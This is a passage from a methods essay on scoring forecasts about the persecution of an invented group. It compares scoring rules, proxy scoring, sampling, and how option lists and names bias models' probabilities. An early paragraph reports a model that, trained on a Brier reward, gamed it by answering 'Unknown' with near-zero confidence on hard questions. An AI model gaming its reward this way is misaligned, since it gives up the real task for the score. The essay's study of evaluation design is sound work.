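Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, favours the logarithmic score because it is the only strictly proper score that is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to what happened. The argument has some force here. If new legal restrictions follow, two forecasters who both gave them a 45 per cent chance foresaw the outcome equally well, and it isn't obvious that one should score worse for how it divided the other 55 per cent.

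The choice of scoring rule has further effects if developers use the score as a training reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five strictly proper rules as rewards for models answering yes-or-no questions about the news, and found that the resulting forecasters differed in calibration and in how much of the probability scale they used. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the model that Chandak and colleagues trained, covers questions with free-text answers. It reports that after training on the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on 40 per cent of samples. Hard questions offered so little expected reward that the model had little incentive to guess, and adding a separate reward for correct answers helped. A fixed list of trajectories prevents this particular behaviour, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

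### How far a miss lies from the outcome

Suppose a third forecaster swaps two of Q's probabilities, putting 0.50 on no change and 0.05 on mass killing. The Brier score stays at 1.065 and the logarithmic score at 1.90, because neither formula uses the order of the options. The ranked score falls from 0.8925 to 0.375, because no change is one step from the actual outcome, a new legal restriction, while mass killing is two steps away. The swap therefore brings the forecast's running totals closer to the outcome's.

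The ranked score penalizes complacency as much as alarmism. A forecast that mirrors Q, with 0.50 on easing and zero on mass killing, also scores 0.8925. The ranked score is therefore safer than severity weights, with which predicting the worst can improve a forecaster's score.

Not everyone accepts that distance should count. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against the ranked score. Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, supports its use for grading medical images but points out that a forecast can give the right answer more probability and still score worse if its errors are lopsided. Suppose the middle one of three categories is correct. A forecast of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 gets a ranked score of 0.09 (after dividing by two, where lower is better), while 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 gets 0.1025.

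Galdran proposes adding up the absolute gaps between the running totals and then squaring the sum. This removes the preference for symmetry, but the result is not a proper score. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 expects a penalty of 0.186 for reporting them, but only 0.15 for putting everything on the middle category. Someone scoring social forecasts should keep the original formula and accept its preference for symmetry.

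The more serious problem is that kinds of persecution may not belong on a single scale. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) notes that the ranked score's penalty rises in equal steps, which implies that the categories are equally far apart. That would make the step from no change to a travel pass as large as the step from detention to mass killing. The order of the categories can also be wrong. A government might take the traders' children into state schools without moving or detaining any adults, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is milder than expulsion.

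Hilfiker and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require the options to lie on a single line. They represent the options as points in a network, with links between neighbours, and their "Resistance score" is strictly proper on any connected network. On a single line, it equals the ranked score. If every option is linked directly to every other, it is a multiple of the Brier score.

For the traders, an author might argue that governments can go from legal restrictions to mass killing without forced movement in between. The network would then link new legal restriction separately to forced movement and to mass killing. P's score would fall from 0.1575 to 0.135, and Q's from 0.8925 to 0.3425. P would still have the better score, but the apparent size of Q's mistake depends heavily on a theory of how persecution develops, which is one of the things the test was supposed to examine.

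The Brier or logarithmic score is therefore better for the main result, with the ranked score beside it to show how far off the misses were. The tester should choose the main score before seeing any forecasts.

### When the reference is a distribution

For an invented society, the reference outcome may be a set of probabilities based on expert estimates and counts of past cases. For the traders, an illustrative set is 0.10 for easing, 0.30 for no change, 0.45 for a new legal restriction, 0.13 for forced movement or detention, and 0.02 for mass killing.

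The tester calculates a forecast's score under each of the five outcomes and averages the scores, weighted by the reference probabilities. P's expected Brier score is 0.691. A forecast identical to the reference would get 0.680, because some uncertainty remains even for a perfect forecaster, so P's score is less poor than it looks beside its earlier 0.41. Subtracting that minimum and reporting only the excess, called the divergence, is clearer.

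| Divergence from the reference | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.011 | 0.422 |
| Logarithmic | 0.050 | infinite |
| Ranked probability | 0.023 | 0.785 |

The Brier divergence is the sum of squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, and the logarithmic divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. Q's logarithmic divergence is infinite because Q gives easing zero probability, while the reference gives it 10 per cent.

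Scoring forecasts against a distribution removes the luck of a single outcome. A forecaster who gives mass killing a 2 per cent chance no longer scores badly because the author happened to write the one scenario in fifty that ended in a massacre. Nobody can replay the river republic as Lee and colleagues replayed their simulated worlds, so its reference distribution is only as reliable as the experts and counts behind it. If the experts' estimates of mass killing range from 1 to 4 per cent, the tester should score the forecasts against both ends of that range and not publish a ranking that changes between them.

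### Scoring against other models

A faster alternative to assembling experts is to score each forecast against an aggregate of other models' forecasts, as Hege and Kutyniok (2026) propose in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*. On existing forecasting data, these proxy scores correlated strongly with scores based on real outcomes, and predicted future performance almost as well as those scores did. The aggregation method mattered a great deal. Simple means and medians could do badly. Averaging the log-odds and then "extremising" the result, which means pushing it away from 50 per cent, worked better.

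The idea comes from work on human forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues used forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to identify the better of two forecasters. With 30 questions, the proxy score was right an estimated 73 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a score based on outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better, presumably because single outcomes are noisy.

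They also proved that the quadratic proxy score is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability. When the proxy is biased, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the proxy's average.

For persecuted groups, that condition may well fail. Suppose the real chance that the government will kill the traders is 2 per cent, but the other models have all learned to connect household counts with genocide, and their average is 60 per cent. Extremising that average with the formula that Witkowski and colleagues used gives 69 per cent. Against that figure, a forecast of 2 per cent has a squared error of 0.45, and a forecast of 70 per cent has an error of almost zero. The score then rewards forecasters for associating certain words with catastrophe, even though nobody wrote a loaded rubric.

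Extremising can also reduce a shared exaggeration. If the models' average were 20 per cent, the same formula would lower it to 6 per cent, nearer the truth. But the justification for extremising is that forecasters hold different evidence. In Witkowski and colleagues' illustration, two people each see a different toss of a biased coin and each put the chance of heads at 68 per cent. Together, their evidence supports 76 per cent. If both had seen the same toss, 68 per cent would already be right. Models that trained on much of the same text and read the same account are probably closer to two people who saw the same toss.

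Models appear to share forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. Even forecasters with unrelated opinions would have some correlation in their errors, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. But Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that the models do have errors in common. Aggregating only the best models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

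Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models how likely travellers were to choose various destinations, and found little consensus even about the most popular ones. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that models share an association about persecution. They can check for one by running the aggregate on disguised historical cases, including many that did not escalate. If the aggregate gives mass killing an average probability of 15 per cent in a set where it followed in 2 per cent of cases, it should not be used to score forecasts.

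### Getting probabilities without showing options

A forecaster given a list of possible trajectories that ends in "mass killing" can infer that the tester has mass killing in mind. The tester can avoid this by asking for an ordinary free-text forecast in many separate sessions and counting how often each trajectory appears. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes a similar two-step method for opinion surveys. A model first answers in its own words, then a second prompt is used to check whether the answer expresses a preference for exactly one of the survey's options.

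For the river traders, a coder would apply the codebook to each answer and assign it to a trajectory by the gravest event it predicts. Answers B and C both count as new legal restriction, and answer A counts as mass killing. Suppose 100 answers from one model come out like this:

| Trajectory | Answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Easing | 4 | 2.0 |
| No change | 18 | 3.8 |
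| New legal restriction | 52 | 5.0 |
| Forced movement or detention | 17 | 3.8 |
| Mass killing | 9 | 2.9 |

Treating the shares as probabilities gives a Brier score of 0.30, a logarithmic score of 0.65 and a ranked score of 0.126. The standard error of a share *f* from *n* answers is √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*). With 100 answers, the 95 per cent interval for mass killing runs from about 5 to 16 per cent. This is narrow enough to show that the model predicts killing fairly often, but not whether it does so in one answer out of twenty or one out of seven.

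Measuring rare predictions takes far more samples. If none of the 100 answers predicted killing, the model's true rate of predicting it could still be as high as 3 per cent, three times the agency's threshold for acting. Measuring a rate of 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 answers. A count of zero also makes the logarithmic score infinite if killing occurs. Adding half an answer to each trajectory's count before calculating the shares is a sensible way to prevent this.

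Sampling noise also makes the Brier score worse on average, by (1 − Σ *f*ⱼ²)/*n*. In this example, that is about 0.007 with 100 answers and 0.07 with ten. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same number of answers from each, or the one with fewer will be at a disadvantage.

Some answers will be too vague to assign to a trajectory, such as "Pressure on the traders will grow." Dropping them assumes that they would have been distributed across the trajectories in the same proportions as the rest. It is better to report their share separately. Wen and Gui do something similar in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, where they turn a forecast into branching timelines with a probability on each path and record the "unresolved mass."

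### Why frequencies may differ from beliefs

The 52 per cent in the table is how often the model wrote about new legal restrictions, which may differ from the probability it would give if asked. A model that gave restrictions a 52 per cent chance and wrote its best guess in each session would predict them in all 100 forecasts. The frequencies also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. A lower temperature generally makes the most common answer even more common.

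Pooling answers from many models may not add much variety. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word examples of everyday categories and compared their answers with people's first answers. In 18 of 20 categories, the most common answer was more dominant among the models than among people. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the models' answers for a tree, against 31 per cent of people's. The difference was largest where texts offer one strong typical example. If genocide is the typical example of what follows a household count, free-text samples could overstate its likelihood in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

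Stated probabilities may also be more accurate than sampled ones. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two methods on nine tasks in which a model predicts how a population will respond. Most general-purpose models came closer to the real distribution when they stated it than when researchers built it from repeated answers. The tasks concerned human choices rather than future events, but the result is still a reason not to assume that sampling is more truthful just because it hides the options.

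A possible compromise is to have the model list what might happen, with a probability for each item, and to code the list afterwards. The model does not see the tester's options, and it can express doubt in a single answer. The items are not independent samples, so the sampling error above does not apply to them.

Asking a model for more numbers can also make its answers less accurate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, had models give several estimates of one probability in a single reply. When the instructions also asked for a weight for each estimate, the average error on problems with a calculable answer rose by 2.75 percentage points. This result may not apply to probabilities over trajectories, which are different events rather than competing estimates of one number. A tester can check by asking some models for forecasts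 with and without the extra numbers, using disguised cases with known outcomes.

### Turning "likely" and "unlikely" into numbers

Many free-text forecasts express probabilities in words, which a scorer may be tempted to convert to numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested whether models and people use such words for the same probabilities in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026). They gave 11 expressions to 19 models, ten times each, asked for a number from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

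The models put the words in the same order as people did, and their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly matched people's. They tended to give the other words higher numbers than people did, including both "unlikely" and "likely". The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human figure is an average of two different readings, since some people take "possible" to mean close to zero and others about fifty.

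Suppose a forecaster writes "Mass killing is possible" and no killing happens. On a yes-or-no question, the squared error is 0.26 if the scorer uses the models' average probability for "possible" and 0.14 if the scorer uses the human average. If the forecaster meant 3 per cent, the error should have been 0.0009.

The probability a model assigns to a word like "possible" can also depend on the statement the word is attached to. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it was attached to a statement they rated as true. A judge model that already rates genocide as likely might therefore assign "possible" a higher probability than the forecaster intended.

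Some models do not use these words consistently. In another test, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Mistral-7B missed by 27, slightly more than the 25 expected from always answering 50. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but no closer to the human averages.

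Even a consistent conversion from words to numbers can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 per cent. In the forecast "New restrictions are likely, forced movement is possible and mass killing is unlikely," the three probabilities add up to about 147 per cent with the models' average meanings and 122 per cent with the human ones. Scaling each total down to 100 gives forced movement 35 or 30 per cent, respectively, although the forecaster may have meant neither. Asking forecasters for numbers is much safer. If the texts already exist, the tester should choose one conversion table before scoring, apply it to every forecaster, and check whether the ranking changes when the human meanings replace the models'.

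## How answer options steer the forecast

Testers usually show every forecaster the same list of options so that the numbers are comparable. The list can change those numbers, because forecasters can infer from it which outcomes the tester has in mind. That inference may be sensible in a prediction market, where whoever wrote the options probably knows something about the country. When the forecast is about an invented republic, forecasters can learn from the list only what its author was thinking about.

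An option list can raise the probability that forecasters assign to an outcome in three ways. The listing effect is the increase from including the outcome as an option at all. The splitting effect is the increase from dividing it into several options, such as shootings, starvation and forced marches. The name effect is the increase from calling the option "genocide" instead of "killing" without changing its definition. Plain names can remove only the name effect, so a list without loaded words may still inflate forecasts.

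### The pull towards equal shares

People who have to divide 100 per cent among several events tend to start from equal shares. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) call this starting point an "ignorance prior" and suggest that people then adjust it too little for what they know. As a result, the probability people give an event depends on how the questioner has divided up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found it in five studies, with both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it.

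A questioner can suggest a partition without listing options. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, give an example of two questions about the same event. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, so the equal share is 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day of next week will be Sunday suggests seven, so the equal share is 1/7.

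A simple formula shows what this could do to a forecast. Let *b* be the forecaster's belief, *w* the strength of the pull towards equal shares, *n* the number of options and *k* the number of those options that cover the event. The forecast is then

(1 − *w*)*b* + *wk*/*n*

Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models people's judgements in a similar way, as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the options are equally likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster believes the chance of mass killing is 2 per cent and has a pull of 30 per cent towards that prior.

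| Option list | Options covering mass killing | Forecast for mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| Five options | 1 | 7.4% |
| Seven options, with easing split into three | 1 | 5.7% |
| Seven options, with mass killing split into three | 3 | 14.3% |

The forecaster has the same belief in every row. Even if it believed that mass killing was impossible, it would still report 6 per cent with the five-option list. A relief agency that acts on any risk above 1 per cent would have to act for every group in the test. A proper scoring rule penalises this error but may not prevent it, because a forecaster that is trying to be honest can still make it.

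The same list could distort the reference outcome. If an expert panel and a model would each give 2 per cent without the list, and each has a 30 per cent pull, both will report 7.4 per cent. The model would then get a perfect score for matching an inflated number. The panel should therefore also see more than one version of the list.

### A replication with 603 people

The original studies of partition priming had only 42 to 144 participants each. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of them with 603 Americans recruited online. It was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. Each participant saw either wordings that suggested two possibilities or wordings that suggested more.

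| Event | Equal share (two-way, many-way wording) | Average answer (two-way, many-way wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day next week | 50%, 14% | 31.9%, 26.7% |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse scoring title among seven teams | 50%, 14% | 27.7%, 25.1% |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 50%, 3% | 19.8%, 18.0% |
| The warmest day next week is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 56.8%, 66.9% |
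| A job applicant receives an offer | 50%, 10% | 59.9%, 47.5% |

All five averages moved in the predicted direction, though the difference for IBM was small enough to be due to chance, and the lacrosse result was significant on only one of the two main tests. The many-way wording raised the answers to the weekday question, so it is unlikely that such wordings simply lower every probability.

Ding and Feldman also offered a hypothetical choice between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's shares rose most. The wording made no clear difference, as 21.0 per cent chose the gamble with the two-way wording and 23.8 per cent with the many-way wording. In the original study, the figures were 23 and 11 per cent respectively. Ding and Feldman judged the replication mostly successful, with effects generally weaker than in the original.

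Dividing the change in the average answer by the change in the equal share gives a rough estimate of the pull. The pull is about 4 per cent for IBM, 8 for lacrosse, 15 for the hottest day, 31 for the job offer and 47 for the weekday question. A pull of 30 per cent is plausible for people, but the right figure depends heavily on the question. The calculation also assumes that everyone adopts the partition the wording suggests, but a third of the people who saw the two-way wording about Sunday answered within five points of 1/7.

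The job question is the most relevant to social forecasts because participants had a description to reason from. In Ding and Feldman's account, participants learned that a company would hire 10 of 100 applicants, then read part of a recommendation letter about one of them. The letter called her bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. Even when the wording pointed to 10 per cent, the average answer was 47.5 per cent. A vivid account of hostile newspapers could similarly outweigh a base rate, whatever the answer options.

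These experiments changed the wording of a question, while Fox and Clemen studied events the questioner had listed. There seems to be no published test of either kind of partition dependence in language models' forecasts.

### Support theory and unpacking

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers another reason why splitting an event might raise its probability. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If *s*(A) is the support for one description and *s*(B) the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

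*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Unpacking an event means describing it by its parts. Suppose "soldiers will kill many traders" has a support of 2 and everything else has 98, which gives 2 per cent. "Soldiers will shoot traders, starve them or march them to death" might bring more to mind and have a support of 4. Its judged probability would then be 4/102, or 3.9 per cent, although the shorter version already covers every killing it describes. Petridis and colleagues note that researchers have long documented this effect in people.

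The two accounts can lead to different predictions. Splitting mass killing into "in the first three months" and "in the last three months" adds an option but should bring few new ways of killing to mind. The forecast should rise substantially, from 7.4 to 11.4 per cent in the earlier example, if the pull towards equal shares causes the splitting effect, and by less if the cause is that unpacking brings more to mind. Fox and Clemen concluded that making events easier to think of could not fully explain their results.

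Asking about each outcome separately doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because people's separate estimates often add up to more than 1. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains this by random error. Suppose somebody estimates a probability by recalling past cases and misreads each case with probability *d*. An event with probability *p* then gets an average estimate of (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*. If exactly one of *n* outcomes must happen, the average estimates add up to 1 + (*n* − 2)*d*. The total is still 1 for two outcomes, but it rises to 1.15 for five outcomes if *d* is 5 per cent. The error also pulls estimates towards one half. At the same error rate, somebody whose real belief in mass killing is 2 per cent would give an average estimate of 6.8 per cent.

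### Two AI systems that did not behave like people

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether two AI systems show the patterns that support theory predicts. One was TypeSafe's Jev, a typed decision model, which means that it writes no text and returns a probability for each option a user supplies. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open-weight language model. The test had 160 items (100 sentence pairs and 60 medical research questions), and exactly one of three labels applied to each. For each label, Li and colleagues asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did. They also asked which of the three applied.

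The probabilities of the three labels should add up to 1. Jev's totals averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items, as people's totals tend to do. Qwen's totals averaged 0.71 and were below 1 on 132 items.

Neither system showed the unpacking effect. "The label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" mean the same thing here, and support theory predicts a higher probability for the version that names the alternatives. Jev's probability for that version was 5.0 percentage points lower on average, and Qwen's was 6.3 points lower.

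Part of Qwen's result comes from how Li and colleagues measured its probabilities. The total of 0.71 is based on how likely the model was to produce "yes" or "no" as its next word. When Qwen wrote its probabilities as numbers, its average for a single label was within one percentage point of the correct 1/3, which implies a total of about 1.03. Li and colleagues also used only one wording for each kind of question, and the items involved labelling texts rather than predicting events. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier found parallels between people and older models such as GPT-4.

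Testers therefore can't correct a model's forecast by subtracting the bias found in people, because the model's bias may differ in size or even direction. They have to measure the bias in each model. Comparing forecasters that answered in different formats is also risky. For the same label, Jev's answers to the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions differed by 9 percentage points on average, and Qwen's differed by 13.

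### When the name overrides the definition

Answer options often have a short name and a longer definition, and two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether typed decision models follow the name or the definition. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 yes-or-no questions about invoices, security alerts, customer service and the work of AI agents. In the normal version, "yes" had a definition such as "A human should inspect this run", and "no" had the opposite one. A second version swapped the two definitions and changed nothing else. A model that follows definitions should choose the same definition in both versions, even though the name attached to it has changed.

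When the options were named "yes" and "no", swapping the names made Laya, an open-weight model, choose a different definition 76.9 per cent of the time. When they were named 0 and 1, the same swap changed only 6.5 per cent of its choices. Laya's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of correct answer, fell from 87.2 to 28.4 per cent with "yes" and "no" but hardly changed with 0 and 1. Jev changed 32.5 per cent of its choices with "yes" and "no" and 2.1 per cent with 0 and 1. Random strings such as "xg6a6" worked about as well as neutral names. He et al. saw a similar problem when they swapped the labels in event coding.

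*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) includes a test in which the options' names and definitions agreed, which avoids the objection that defining "yes" as "no" is simply confusing. The models had to decide whether to escalate invented customer-support tickets, and only the definitions stated the rule. Calling the options "escalate" and "hold" rather than A and B made both models worse at applying the rule. One version of Laya was right 74.2 per cent of the time with the meaningful names and 89.3 per cent with the letters. For Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, the figures were 78.9 and 90.9 per cent.

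A model called VON scored 85.2 per cent whatever the answer options were called, because its software passes only their definitions to the model and uses the names only to report the answer. Laya's software puts each name in front of its definition. Azizi and colleagues confirmed that this difference was the cause by changing this one step in both systems. With the names removed, renaming the options no longer changed the results of three versions of Laya. With the names added, VON's accuracy on ordinary classification tasks was 85.7 per cent when names agreed with definitions and 22.8 per cent when they contradicted them.

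Suppose a social forecasting test has an option called "ethnic cleansing", defined as "The government moves the traders to another town". The scorer uses the definition, so even a relocation scheme with new houses would count. Forecasters that go by the name would be predicting a different event. One might give the option 2 per cent because ethnic cleansing is rare, although it would have given a relocation 15 per cent. Another might give it 40 per cent because the phrase fits the scenario's hostile newspapers and household count. If the government then relocated the traders, the second forecaster would score better, even though it based its estimate on the option's name.

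Neither study used atrocity vocabulary or asked for forecasts, so it is unclear which of these errors is more likely. The typed decision models that Azizi and colleagues tested had only about 320 to 420 million parameters, and a large current model may follow definitions much more closely. However, the effect also appeared in ordinary language models with 7 billion parameters.

### Designing the list

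The following design is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it on forecasts about persecuted groups.

The model should first give a free-text forecast, listing the outcomes it considers possible and their probabilities. It should then receive the option list in a new session, so that it can't copy its earlier figures.

A free-text answer may be less accurate than one chosen from a list. A model may leave out mass killing because it assigns it a probability too low to mention, or by oversight, which a list would correct. Testing both formats on disguised real cases can show which comes closer to what happened.

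Leaving the options unnamed is safest. The forecaster can see a list of definitions and write a probability after each, while the tester keeps the short names in a separate key, much as VON's software does. If the software requires names, plain behavioural ones such as "killing" are probably better than letters. Letters worked well in tests with two options, but when Sun and colleagues tried them with Laya on 683 questions with three to sixteen options, accuracy fell from 56.4 to 27.8 per cent. They treat this as only a rough guide because Laya did poorly on those questions even with the original names.

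Telling the model to ignore the option names helps much less than renaming the options. When Azizi and colleagues added this instruction, Laya's accuracy on the support tickets rose by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 15.1 points when they renamed the options "A" and "B".

The definitions should contain similar amounts of detail. In the first version of the support-ticket test, one option stated the full rule and the other said only "none of the above applies". Swapping the letters A and B between them changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 15.3 percentage points. When both definitions were equally specific, the swap changed accuracy by 3.1 points. Azizi and colleagues concluded that the first version had measured a preference for the more specific definition. A list of answer options for the river traders could easily have the same flaw.

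| Trajectory | Uneven definition | Matched definition |
|---|---|---|
| Easing | Things improve | The government lifts at least one current restriction on the traders |
| No change | None of the others | The government keeps its current restrictions on the traders as they are |
| New legal restriction | New laws | The government takes away a right or permission that the traders now have |
| Forced movement or detention | The traders are rounded up | Soldiers or police force at least 100 traders from their homes or confine them |
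| Mass killing | Soldiers burn the river towns, shoot the men and drown families in their boats | Soldiers, police or armed civilians kill at least 100 traders |

The matched definition of "no change" also avoids the word "not". Azizi and colleagues found that adding "Is it false that" to the start of a yes-or-no question hardly changed the probabilities that typed decision models returned, so nearly all their answers to the negated questions were the opposite of the correct ones. VON had the same problem.

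Even with the matched list, the outcome would count as "no change" if a mob killed twenty traders and the government kept its restrictions as they were. The author can close this gap by lowering the threshold for killing or adding an option for other violence, but each extra option changes the equal shares.

Every list needs options for easing and no change, because without them a forecaster can't say that the danger will pass, but including them does not make the list neutral. In the five-option list, three options are worse than the present, so a forecaster who gave every option equal probability would put the chance of deterioration at 60 per cent before reading the account. Splitting easing into three options would reduce this to 43 per cent (three of seven). No number of options for each side is obviously correct, so the tester should use several ways of dividing the outcomes and publish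 the range of results.

The options should also appear in different orders. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models completing a text can disproportionately favour some options, such as the first. Sun and colleagues cite an independent test in which reordering the options changed 43.3 per cent of a typed decision model's choices. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models reason about other people's beliefs, shuffles the options for every question. It also includes an option for uncertainty, which a forecasting test doesn't need because the probabilities already express it. Five rotated orders are enough to put each of five trajectories in every position once. If the tester uses the ranked probability score, a program can restore the original order before scoring.

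To separate the three effects, the tester can give the same accounts to the same model in four versions. The averages below are invented.

| Version | Average probability of mass killing |
|---|---|
| The model writes its own list | 2% |
| Five options with plain names | 7% |
| Seven options with plain names, and mass killing split into three | 14% |
| Five options, with mass killing renamed "genocide" | 11% |

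Here the listing effect is 5 percentage points, the splitting effect is 7 and the name effect is 4. Both five-option versions must define mass killing identically, and both must give it a name; otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of a loaded name with the effect of having any name. A further version with a different plain name, such as "deadly violence", shows how much the forecast changes when one plain name replaces another. The tester should also run one version twice to see how much the results vary by chance. Sun and colleagues did this with Jev and found that at most 1.33 per cent of its choices changed between identical runs, so chance could not explain the much larger effect of "yes" and "no".

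Forecasts made under different partitions can be used to estimate the forecaster's real belief, but a small error in one forecast can change the estimate a lot. If the simple mixture is right, forecasts of 7.4 and 14.3 per cent imply a pull of about 30 per cent and a belief of about 2 per cent. If the first forecast were one point higher, at 8.4 per cent, the same calculation would give a belief of 4.4 per cent, more than double. Clemen and Ulu propose a method for reducing partition dependence and report preliminary evidence that it works for people. For language models, it is better to report the spread between partitions than to publish a corrected number.

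### Plain names and euphemisms

People from persecuted groups may object to neutral names because governments have described deportation as "resettlement" and killing as "special measures". A test that uses such names could help make atrocities sound routine. The names could also distort the forecasts. A model might give "resettlement" a high probability because governments resettle people for many ordinary reasons, such as building dams. A relief agency that read "30 per cent chance of resettlement" might not realise that the option meant soldiers driving families out at gunpoint.

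Vague names for answer options can hide how severe an event is, but a name can be specific without passing moral judgement. "Population transfer" leaves out who acts and whether anyone has a choice. "Soldiers force at least 100 traders out of the river towns and stop them from returning" contains no atrocity vocabulary, and it conveys severity better than "ethnic cleansing" because it includes the force, the scale and the ban on return. Letters and random strings also hide severity from readers who see only the results, so the published results should always include the definitions.

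An author can check for euphemism by asking one group of people to rank the option names by how much harm they suggest, and another group to rank the definitions. If an option ranks much lower by name than by definition, its name understates the harm. Both groups should include people from communities that have experienced such measures. The tester can also add a version with the euphemism alongside the one with the loaded name. If "resettlement", "forced removal" and "ethnic cleansing" get clearly different probabilities under the same definition, the model is responding to the names, and the main result should come from the version that shows only definitions.

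Plain options leave out the legal and moral classification of the act. The forecaster doesn't need it to predict what soldiers will do, but the forecast's readers may need it. The tester can add it after the forecasts are in, for example by noting which outcomes would meet the Early Warning Project's definition of a mass killing.
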